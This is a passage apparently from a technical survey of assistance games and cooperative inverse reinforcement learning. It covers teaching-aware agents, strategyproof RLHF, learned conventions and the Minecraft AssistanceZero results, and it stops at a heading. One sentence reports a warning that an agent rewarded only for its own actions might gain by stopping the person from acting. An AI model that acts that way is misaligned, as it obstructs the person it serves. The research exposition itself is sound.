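The definitions are circular, because Q depends on b′, b′ depends on π_H, and π_H depends on Q. A solution is a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. Fisac and colleagues look for one by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

The problem may have more than one solution. Suppose the person can press a red or a blue button, and the agent then fetches a red or a blue object. The natural convention is for the red button to mean the red object, but if both parties expect it to mean the blue one, neither can gain by switching alone. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the most obvious convention, and leave modeling how people do this to later work.

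They calculated how often a person and an agent would cook the correct recipe out of four. In the first column of results, the person ignores the agent's uncertainty and the agent uses ordinary IRL. In the second, the person teaches and the agent knows it.

| Person's reliability | Ordinary IRL | Teaching and pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
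| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both parties behave differently between the two columns, so the table can't show which of them caused the improvement. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the two separately in a similar cooking task. They tried four versions of the agent, which differed in whether it expected teaching and whether it expected mistakes. Averaged over these versions, the pair succeeded 94% of the time with a perfectly rational person who taught and 91% of the time with a noisy one. When the person didn't teach, the figures were 70% and 41%. The person's behaviour mattered more than the agent's model of it, although an agent that expects teaching can also misread someone who isn't teaching.

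When a demonstrator knows that the agent is learning, the best way to teach can be to do nothing. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, while soup needs meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. A person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, but a person who wants a sandwich waits, because adding bread would be useful but wouldn't show which meal they want. The agent knows that someone who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes, so it infers from the pause that the person wants a sandwich.

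### Making the planning faster

The coordinator's problem is hard to solve because there are so many rules to consider. With two ingredients, each party has three options at every step, including doing nothing. A rule for the person picks one option for each recipe, so six recipes give 3⁶ = 729 rules. Pairing each rule with each of the agent's three actions gives 2,187 combinations.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. The person knows θ, so once the planner has fixed how the agent will respond to each possible action, it can calculate the person's best action directly. Let σ be a plan for the agent, made up of an action a_R now and a further plan σ(a_H) for each thing the person might do. If s includes θ, the value of a_H to the person is

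Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = E[V(s′, σ(a_H))],

and the value of the plan is

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ),

where the sum runs over the person's actions. For a perfectly rational person, π_H puts all its weight on the action with the highest Q_H. Malik and colleagues prove that in this case the method still finds an optimal policy for the agent. At each step, the planner considers only the agent's actions (3 instead of 2,187 in the example).

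With two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three, they took 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the values Q_H, as it does under the Boltzmann rule.

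Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They described one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. The student used the cooperative solution and the observer used ordinary IRL. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they had treated both robots in much the same way, and one said they had chosen ingredients with either robot "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests that people may teach even when they know the agent doesn't expect it. However, most participants had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps.

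### One round of reasoning

Even the faster methods have to plan over the agent's possible beliefs, which takes too long for most tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which it is enough for the demonstrator and the agent to do a single round of reasoning about each other.

They begin with a problem that affects ordinary IRL. A person and an agent are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add the third before the agent adds the fourth. The shape is either wide, which needs both new blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

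Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the agent gives it a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. An agent that uses IRL assumes that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the agent would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and would have completed it too, so the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

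In general, an agent that starts with probability p on the wide shape can't raise it above 2p/(1 + p), however rational it assumes the person to be. If p is below 1/3, this limit is below one half.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's agent avoids this by reasoning in four steps. It imagines a person who ignores the agent, then an agent that applies IRL to that person, then a person who teaches that agent. Finally, it interprets the real person's action as that teacher's. The imagined agent in the second step must be slightly noisy. If it chooses between its options by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the teacher's expected scores are:

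| Person's move | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A teacher who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and one who wants the tall shape should start on top. Each move now identifies one goal, so when the real agent sees a block at the side, it infers that the teacher wants the wide shape and completes it. Without the noise, the imagined agent would complete the tall shape after either move. Both moves would then be equally good for either goal, so the teacher's choice between them would not reveal the goal.

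Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, finds the teacher's best moves for each goal. It then checks that no move is best for more than one goal and that, after each of these moves, the pair can still earn as much as if the agent had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game that passes both checks action-separable. They prove that the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game and not just for the next step, since the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would and no policies could do better. Once the values for a known goal are available, the running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each party.

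The paperclip game is not action-separable. It has infinitely many values of θ and only three possible demonstrations, and at θ = 0.49 teaching the agent reduces the reward from the demonstration by 0.02. The theorem requires this loss to be zero.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their agent corrigible, meaning that the person can redirect it whatever it believed at first. This guarantee assumes a perfectly rational teacher. In the example above, if the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, a block at the side raises the agent's belief in the wide shape from 20% to 71%. The belief rises to 95% with β = 10, but only to 31% with β = 1, and the agent then builds the wrong shape. Their tests were calculations like these for the two-shape example, over a range of starting beliefs, so they do not show whether real people would discover the code.

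### When people want different things

In an assistance game, the person benefits from teaching the agent because both receive the same reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves several people and tries to maximize some combination of their rewards, such as the total. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may gain by misrepresenting it.

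If people care much more about what the agent does later than about their own demonstrations, demonstrating is like voting, and an impossibility theorem by Gibbard applies. If the agent is deterministic, at least one person will have no strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, unless one person decides everything or the agent only ever chooses between two courses of action.

Fickinger and colleagues show how someone might exploit an ordinary IRL algorithm. The agent pools demonstrations from two people on a small grid and infers a single reward from them. Since the algorithm matches the average of the demonstrations, the second person can exaggerate to cancel out the first. For example, if the second person wants the average path to cross 6 squares of some type and the first person's path crosses 2, the second person's path should cross 10. When the two people wanted similar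 things, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. But when the first cared only about a feature that was worth nothing to the second, the best demonstration Fickinger and colleagues found for the second wasn't honest.

### Making it costly to mislead

Unlike a voter, a demonstrator experiences the consequences of their own choices while demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues examine this in a bandit game. Each person knows what every arm is worth to them, and their values add up to 1. In each round, the agent either lets one person pull an arm or pulls one itself. It observes the choices but not the rewards.

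Helping several people is harder than helping one, even if everyone is honest. In one case, two people value arm A at 0.51 and arm B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1, so A is worth 1.02 in total and B is worth 1.98. In a second case, the first two value A at 1 and B at 0, while the third values A at 0.49 and B at 0.51, so the totals are 2.49 and 0.51. In both cases, two people always pull A and one always pulls B, so the agent can't tell which arm is better for the group. Whatever it does, it will keep losing reward in at least one of the two cases. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when an agent first watches several perfectly rational people and then commits to one arm, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With one such person, the regret would be zero.

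The cost of pulling a worse arm discourages lying. Suppose each person pulls T times and the agent then pulls once. Let R* be the value of a person's favourite arm and Δ the gap between it and their next best. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if

T > R*/((1 − γ)Δ),

then any strategy that pulls the favourite less than a fraction γ of the time is worse than an honest one. For example, someone who values their favourite at 0.6 and the next arm at 0.4 will lose by misleading the agent in more than half of seven pulls. Four false pulls cost at least 0.8, and the agent's single pull can't be worth more than 0.6.

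The agent can use this to hold an honest vote. It counts each person's most frequent arm as their vote and pulls the arm with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person has to pull a worse arm at least half the time, and if T is large enough, they lose more by doing so than they could gain from the vote. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the demonstrations now matter more to people than what the agent does afterwards. If the agent went on to pull 1,000 times instead of once, a person could gain up to 1,000 times as much by lying, and the person in the example would have to make more than 6,000 pulls for the same argument to hold.

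Having to pull an arm even once can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose someone values three arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and two other people will vote, one for the second arm and one for the third. An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average if the agent breaks it at random, while a vote for the second arm is worth 0.4. The lie therefore gains 0.07 if voting only means announcing a choice. If voting means pulling the arm, the person also loses 0.2 by pulling the second arm instead of the first.

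Fickinger and colleagues also describe an agent that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People then have to choose arms in order of preference, and the agent learns the whole ranking. With M arms, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this agent achieves. Some loss is unavoidable because a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one arm to another.

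### Honest comparisons

People who compare outputs for an AI company don't face this downside, because they don't have to live with their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system learns a reward function from these comparisons and then finds a policy that maximizes it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study when the people making the comparisons, known as labelers, have a reason to answer honestly. In their model, an option's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of its features, and the labeler can answer as though their weights were different.

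In one of their examples, the first labeler cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Option a has 1/2 of each feature, while option b has 3/4 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labelers are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 0.75, so the system chooses a. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the two labelers' weights on feature 2 cancel out, and the system chooses b. The first labeler's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

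Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest labeler can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group under one existing method. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting. Strategyproofness greatly limits how well a method can do, because Gibbard's theorem and related results apply here too. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total for k labelers, however much data it has.

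They avoid this by also assuming that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The first labeler in the example could then no longer get more of feature 1 by lying about feature 2. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights and takes the median for each feature. If the estimates were exact, this would be a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad. A labeler who likes a feature already counts as a vote for it, so claiming to like it more changes nothing. To allow for errors in the estimates, the algorithm evaluates each policy using the least favourable medians that fit the data.

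With n comparisons per labeler and d features, a labeler can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is smaller when the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these impractical in many applications.

The policy's shortfall from the best possible average reward is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), and the second term also depends on coverage. Having four times as many labelers would halve the first term but quadruple the second, so each labeler would have to make 64 times as many comparisons to halve the second term too. The first term shrinks because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as more labelers join. That assumption fails when a majority mildly likes something that a minority strongly dislikes. If 60% of labelers give a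 feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the average is −0.34, but the median stays at 0.1 however many labelers the company hires.

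## Can the agent and the person both adapt and still do well together?

The theorem that an assistance game has an optimal pair of policies assumes that the person and the agent coordinate perfectly before they start. Most people begin using an assistant without such an agreement, so the person and the agent each have to work out what the other's actions mean while the other is still changing.

If the agent and the person each do their best given what the other does, they can still do poorly together. Suppose a person wants tea, coffee and juice equally often, but can only press a left or a right button. The agent sees which button was pressed and brings a drink. If the agent always brings tea, the person's choice of button makes no difference, so they may press at random. The agent can then do no better than always bring tea. The person gets the right drink a third of the time, and neither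 of them can improve on this alone. If the left button meant tea and the right button meant coffee, the person would get the right drink two thirds of the time.

### Judging the pair together

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how a person and an agent can learn such conventions by playing a one-step assistance game many times. In each round, the person learns their current preference θ and acts. The agent sees the person's action but not θ, and responds with its own action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The agent sees this reward but not what its other responses would have earned. The person knows θ, so they can work out what every combination of actions would have earned. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in reaction to how the two have played.

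To judge the pair, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret over T rounds as

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − (total reward the pair collected),

where the maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies, π_H for the person and π_A for the agent. With α = 1, this compares the two with the best pair of policies in hindsight. Suppose the person wants each drink 200 times in 600 rounds. The best pair gets 400 rounds right, so a pair that gets 200 right has an assistance regret of 200. A smaller α lowers the standard. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the benchmark is 253 and the regret is 53.

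Their main result uses this lower standard. They give learning algorithms for the person and the agent whose assistance regret is at most on the order of

M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) + M_H M_A √T,

where M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions open to the person and the agent. Since this grows more slowly than T, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. In the drinks example, this means getting at least 42% of the drinks right, which is better than always bringing tea.

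### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The first difficulty is the number of possible policies. With N preferences, M_H actions for the person and M_A for the agent, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies, which is about 30 billion for ten preferences and five actions each. For any given agent policy, the person's best action for each preference is easy to find, so only the agent's policies need to be compared. There are 3,125 of them in this example, but about 10²⁶ if each party has 20 actions.

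Choosing the agent's policy can still be hard. Suppose a workshop assistant can bring one of three toolboxes. The first has the tools for jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second for jobs 1, 2 and 5, and the third for jobs 3, 4 and 6. The person has two signals, so the assistant can use only two of the boxes. The best choice is the second and third, which together cover all six jobs. A planner that started with the box covering the most jobs would choose the first, and could then add only one more job.

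This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can always cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of what the best choice covers, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any coverage problem into an assistance game like the one in the workshop. An efficient learning algorithm with a better factor than 1 − 1/e would therefore solve coverage problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

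The algorithm's 1 − 1/e guarantee relies on each extra response helping less when the agent already has many useful ones. The algorithm first plans with mixtures of responses, such as 60% of one toolbox and 40% of another, because the best mixture is easy to find. It then randomly rounds the mixture to a definite policy, which on average keeps at least 63% of the mixture's value. The hardness result applies to games that can grow without limit. In a game where the agent has only 3,125 policies, a computer could compare them all.

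### A steady person and a quick agent

Each party chooses its own policy, but the two policies must also end up fitting together. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the person's algorithm uses the preferences so far to pick a policy for each party, and the person follows their own. The agent doesn't see the policy picked for it, so it has to find good responses by trial and error. It keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions and gives more weight to recent rewards.

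They prove that

assistance regret ≤ regret of the plan + tracking regret of the agent + δT.

The plan's regret is what the pair would lose if the agent followed the plan perfectly. Tracking regret compares the agent's reward with the reward of a benchmark that may switch policies as often as the plan does. The probability that the plan switches more often than expected is δ, which can be set to 1/T.

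The agent needs time to adjust whenever the person changes the plan. If the left button used to mean tea and now means juice, the agent will bring some unwanted tea before it learns the new meaning. Changing the plan every round would make everything the agent had learned out of date, but never changing it would leave the person stuck with their first guess.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a planner that switches only about √T times in T rounds, if we ignore logarithmic factors and the size of the game. The agent's tracking regret grows like √(Tp), where p is the number of switches, so with p = √T it grows like T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the person would switch about 100 times and the agent's regret would be around 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Over 100 million rounds, the person would switch about 10,000 times and the regret would be around a million, or 0.01 per round. If the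 person switched every round, p would equal T and the bound would grow like T, which is no better than the maximum loss in every round.

Two techniques keep the number of switches low. The planner usually keeps its current mixture unless new evidence has made a different one much more likely. It also uses the same random numbers every time it rounds a mixture, so the policy stays the same if the mixture does.

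The theorem assumes much more about the person than about the agent. The agent only has to know its own actions and see the rewards, and it can use any algorithm with the best possible tracking regret. The person has to know the value of every combination of actions for every preference and follow a sophisticated planning algorithm. Real people form habits and keep to them for a while, which might give the agent time to adapt. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary habits lead to a good convention, since a person's fixed habit can be to press buttons at random.

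### Agreeing on a code

The person and the agent can do better if they agree on a code before they start. When the person's plan changes, the person signals this with an agreed sequence of actions, then uses further actions to encode the agent's new policy. The agent follows that policy exactly until the next change.

In the drinks example, the agent has nine possible policies (one of three drinks for each button), so four presses are enough to identify one. For a game of a million rounds, the special sequence has 40 presses, chosen at random in advance, so the probability that it ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. Each change therefore takes 44 rounds, during which the person may not get the drinks they want.

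With about √T changes, the assistance regret now grows only like √T, apart from logarithms. No algorithm can improve on √T, because the agent needs that much experience even in some games where the person has only one action and so can't communicate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the parties could achieve the same rate without first agreeing on a code. Outside the model, a person could tell the agent that the left button now means juice, but the game allows communication only through actions.

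### Preferences chosen to defeat the pair

These results assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the pair plays. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no learning algorithm can guarantee that assistance regret grows more slowly than T. The drinks example, with its three preferences and two signals, is enough to show this.

Suppose an adversary picks the person's preference each round, after seeing everything so far. The reward is 1 if the agent brings the right drink and 0 otherwise. At the end of the game, one of the three drinks must have been wanted in at most a third of the rounds. A pair of policies that used one button for each of the other two drinks would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds.

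The learners can't do as well. The adversary can work out how likely each party is to take each action next, though not which action it will take. If the pair would get tea or coffee right at most half the time, the adversary picks that drink. Otherwise, one of the two buttons must make the agent bring tea more than half the time, and the other must make it bring coffee more than half the time, since one button can't do both. Whichever button the person presses, the agent then brings juice less than half the time, so the adversary picks juice.

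The learners are therefore right in at most half the rounds on average. Their assistance regret is at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6, or 100 over 600 rounds. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the same argument gives a lower bound of (N − 2)T/(2N), which is 0.4T when N is 10.

The proof relies on the two parties making their random choices independently. If they could share a secret random number each round and use it to decide which drink to leave out, they would be right two thirds of the time whatever the adversary did.

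The figure of T/6 is for α = 1. By the lower standard of 63%, a pair that is right half the time has no regret in the drinks example, because 63% of two thirds is 42%. With ten preferences and nine signals, however, the best pair is right at least 90% of the time, and 63% of that is 57%, so the adversary can keep the learners below the lower standard too.

The chooser in this proof knows both parties' policies and always picks the preference they are worst at serving. A real person's preferences may also depend on what the agent does, but people don't usually change what they want in order to make their assistant fail. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reaction, but not one limited to milder reactions, such as getting tired of tea after having it three times in a row.

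### Announcing the agent's policy

An agent can spare the person some guesswork by announcing what it will do, as in the maze model of Kleine Büning and colleagues. Each policy the agent commits to for an episode in effect gives the person a different maze. The agent can therefore vary the conditions the person acts under, which helps it identify the reward.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single episode can be enough to identify the true reward, up to a positive scale and an added constant, if the person responds optimally and the agent can give the person's actions any effects it likes. Under these conditions, there is some agent policy to which the person's response fits no other reward. Their model assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

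A case with three places shows how the proof works. Suppose they are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to the person. The agent arranges things so that the person's first action always leads to each place with equal probability. At each place, the person can choose a second action instead:

- At one place, the second action leads to the worst place with probability 7/15 and the best with probability 8/15. If the person prefers the first action, the middle place must be worth at least 0.6.
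- At another, it leads to the worst, middle and best places with probabilities 3/15, 10/15 and 2/15. If the person again prefers the first action, the middle place must be worth at most 0.6.

The two choices together show that the middle place is worth exactly 0.6 on this scale. A choice at the remaining place shows which end of the scale is better.

The agent would already need to know the number 0.6 to set these probabilities. The construction is therefore more useful for checking a guess than for discovering the reward, and Kleine Büning and colleagues show that it lets the agent check any guess in one episode. However, if the guess is right, the person finds both actions equally good at the first two places, and the agent would learn less if they happened to choose the second action.

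Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that few agents have so much control over the environment. For less powerful agents, they propose an algorithm that narrows down the possible rewards over many episodes. It picks a reward consistent with all the person's responses so far, commits to the best policy for that reward, and uses the person's new response to rule out more rewards.

The average regret provably goes to zero if the person responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and can always expose a harmful mistake. The last condition means that whenever a wrong guess about what the person wants leads the agent to a bad policy, at least one of the person's best responses to that policy must be inconsistent with the guess. In a maze, this condition could fail if a wrong guess led the agent to open a single corridor that the person would walk down whatever they wanted, because the agent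 would then see no evidence of its mistake.

The experiments tested the approach with a simulated person, on a 7-by-7 grid with three hidden rewards, where the agent could unlock two of the four doors around the person at a time, and on random environments with 200 states. After a few episodes, the agent did much better than standard IRL applied to the person's first response. When the person's behavior was noisy, watching them respond to new policies also helped more than collecting further runs in the original environment.

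Even when the agent knows the reward, planning is harder with a noisy person than with one who responds optimally. If the person responds optimally, some policy for the agent is best from every starting state, but there may be no such policy if the person is Boltzmann. The standard method of planning backwards from later states is then not guaranteed to find the best policy to commit to, so Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximate methods instead.

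### Practising on a model of the person

If we hold the person's policy fixed, only the agent has to adapt. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this simplification in a much larger assistance game. A person builds a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, and the agent helps without being shown the plan. The world has 1,100 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both parties gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

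Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm. Most of the agent's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding only the agent's own correct actions made little difference, and they warn that such a reward could be dangerous because the agent might gain by stopping the person from acting. The agent trained with the best version of PPO built 7% of the house.

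AssistanceZero makes prediction a separate task. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. The agent uses these predictions to simulate what might follow from each of its actions, then picks one that leads to good results. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go in a similar way but could calculate the consequences of a move exactly. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house than the person did alone.

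An agent trained this way is only as good as the model of the person it practised with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. They then compared several models with these recordings. The table shows three of the models. A lower prediction error means that the model predicted the actions of people building alone more accurately.

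| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing model built far too quickly and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitator predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. Adding planning to the imitator brought its speed close to that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that an imitator with a memory predicted people better than one that was given only the current state. They suggest the memory lets a single model represent people with different levels of skill.

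The final agent was trained with the simulated person that combined imitation and planning. When tested with the agent, that same simulated person needed 179 actions, compared with 245 alone. An agent trained to copy a human assistant saved only about four actions.

Real people then tested the agent. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then in random order alone, with each of the two agents, and with an expert human assistant. Participants took significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero agent than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the agent that copied a human assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero agent responded to corrections. For example, if someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, the agent would remove others.

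These results show that an agent trained on a fixed model of people can help real people, even though they don't behave exactly like the model. But the participants had a blueprint to follow and built only one house with each assistant, so the results don't show what happens as a person and an agent get used to each other. After a month, a person might leave all the walls to the agent, or learn to place a few blocks just to show it what they want. The agent could respond to such changes only as far as its training had prepared it to, because its model of people comes from the original recordings.

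Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was completed. The simulated user would determine which kinds of people the assistant was prepared for.

### When each party models the other

Both parties could start with a list of policies the other might be following and update their beliefs as they play, instead of assuming the other is fixed. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in a game repeated forever, two such parties converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions. Each must act optimally given its beliefs, and each must give some positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the policy the other is really following. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither party could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone.

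The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list of policies for which this condition holds. Each party uses the list to predict the other, so the list must include each party's best response to its beliefs about which listed policy the other follows.

For some short lists of policies, players who consider only the policies on the list will also follow one of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player's list contains policies that cooperate until some round, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. The list also includes a policy that never defects first. A player with these beliefs will cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, so its own policy is on the list too. *Nonparametric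 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

Longer lists of possible policies tend to leave out the players' own policies. Suppose an agent considers every policy that a computer can calculate within one second per move. Finding the best response to all of them takes far longer than a second, so the agent's own policy is not on the list. A person who used the same list would therefore assign zero probability to the agent's actual policy.

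Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing time. In many repeated games, if the players can learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of policies, their best responses fall outside that set. The game of matching pennies gives some intuition. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each could learn to predict the other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible.

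*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) presents a large list of policies that does contain its own best responses. These policies can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, which would normally create a paradox, but the oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases. A player can use the oracle to predict someone who is also predicting them, and the resulting policy is still on the list.

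A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn how their environment works, because a player who always does what currently seems best can stop exploring too soon, like the greedy learner in the assistive bandit. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even then, because its randomness keeps them exploring.

No real computer has a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that the policies can be limit-computable, meaning a program could calculate better and better approximations to them. But the program is not guaranteed to detect when its approximation is good enough to use, so the result is not a practical method for building an assistant.

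Even if the agent and the person reach an equilibrium, the agent may not help much. If the person presses buttons at random and the agent always brings tea, they are also in a Nash equilibrium, but a better convention would get twice as many drinks right. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on how communication develops, which often shows that the parties reach some equilibrium but not that they reach the best one. Their own guarantee avoids this problem by comparing the pair with the best convention, but it holds only if the person follows their algorithm.

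## What happens when the agent assumes the wrong kind of demonstrator?

An agent that meets a new person doesn't know whether they are an expert, a beginner or a teacher, but each method for learning from people assumes an answer. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may interpret a beginner's mistakes as an unusual preference, or an everyday task as an attempt to teach it.

### Mistaking a learner for an expert, and the reverse

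Giles and Chan tested both mistakes on a slippery 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward square has a whole-number value from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible reward combinations. The simulated demonstrator is either a fixed Boltzmann chooser or a Q-learner, which moves its estimate for each action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value it expects from the next square.

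The agent uses Bayesian IRL. If it assumes the person is learning, it calculates what a learner with each of the 25 rewards would have believed at every stage and compares those beliefs with the recorded choices.

The agent starts by giving the true reward a probability of 4%. With β = 2, an agent that mistook a learner for a fixed demonstrator had barely raised this probability after 181 runs, and one that mistook a fixed demonstrator for a learner did no better. The earliest runs misled both agents most, because a learner only gradually comes to behave as the first agent expects of an expert, while the second agent expects clumsy behaviour at first but sees skill. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

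Assuming the wrong learning rule usually did less harm than assuming a fixed demonstrator. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the person is a Q-learner, and at λ = 1 they use "direct evaluation", which uses only the total reward received after each action. When the true λ was 0.5, the agent gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as assuming a fixed demonstrator.

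However, these rules are similar to each other, and the agent always knew the correct β. Nobody knows whether human learning is similar enough to them for the same tolerance to apply. Giles and Chan did not test real people, and their exact calculations would be too slow with many more possible rewards.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other departures from rationality. In random environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator impaired the agent's learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An agent that assumes the person can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

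### Why a learner can reveal more

When it assumed the right kind of demonstrator, Giles and Chan's agent sometimes learned more from a beginner than from an expert. In their simplest example, action A usually gives an apple and action B usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. At ε = 0.5 the choice doesn't affect the outcome, so an expert chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer.

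A beginner doesn't know this. Suppose the fruit they like is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. They try A and get an apple. They choose A again 73% of the time if they like apples and 27% of the time if they don't. An agent that sees them repeat A can therefore raise its belief that they like apples from 50% to 73%, whatever ε is.

A harder test used four rewards that differed only by potential shaping. As expected, the agent learned nothing from the expert in 500 runs, but it became almost certain of the true reward when it learned from a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5. This is consistent with Jacq and colleagues' proof that shaping never changes a soft improvement, because the result depends on what the learner believes at the start.

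Suppose the person who may love or hate the park starts with estimates of zero for every action and stays in the park once. If they love the park, their estimate for staying rises to 1.10, and they will stay again 75% of the time. If they hate it, the estimate falls to −0.90, and they will stay again 29% of the time, because the estimate for leaving is still zero. But if the park-hating person had started with estimates of −4 for both actions in the park, their estimate for staying would become −0.90 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.90. This is 1.10 above their estimate for leaving, so they too would stay 75% of the time. The agent can tell the two people apart only because it knows their initial estimates.

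On the grid, the Q-learner could be more informative than the expert at β = 2, but the expert was more informative at β = 10. Giles and Chan also tried random environments with three to six states. There, a single run from a learner was less informative than one from an expert, but 200 learner runs together were more informative than 200 expert runs. An expert behaves much the same way in every run, while a learner reacts to each new experience.

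### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

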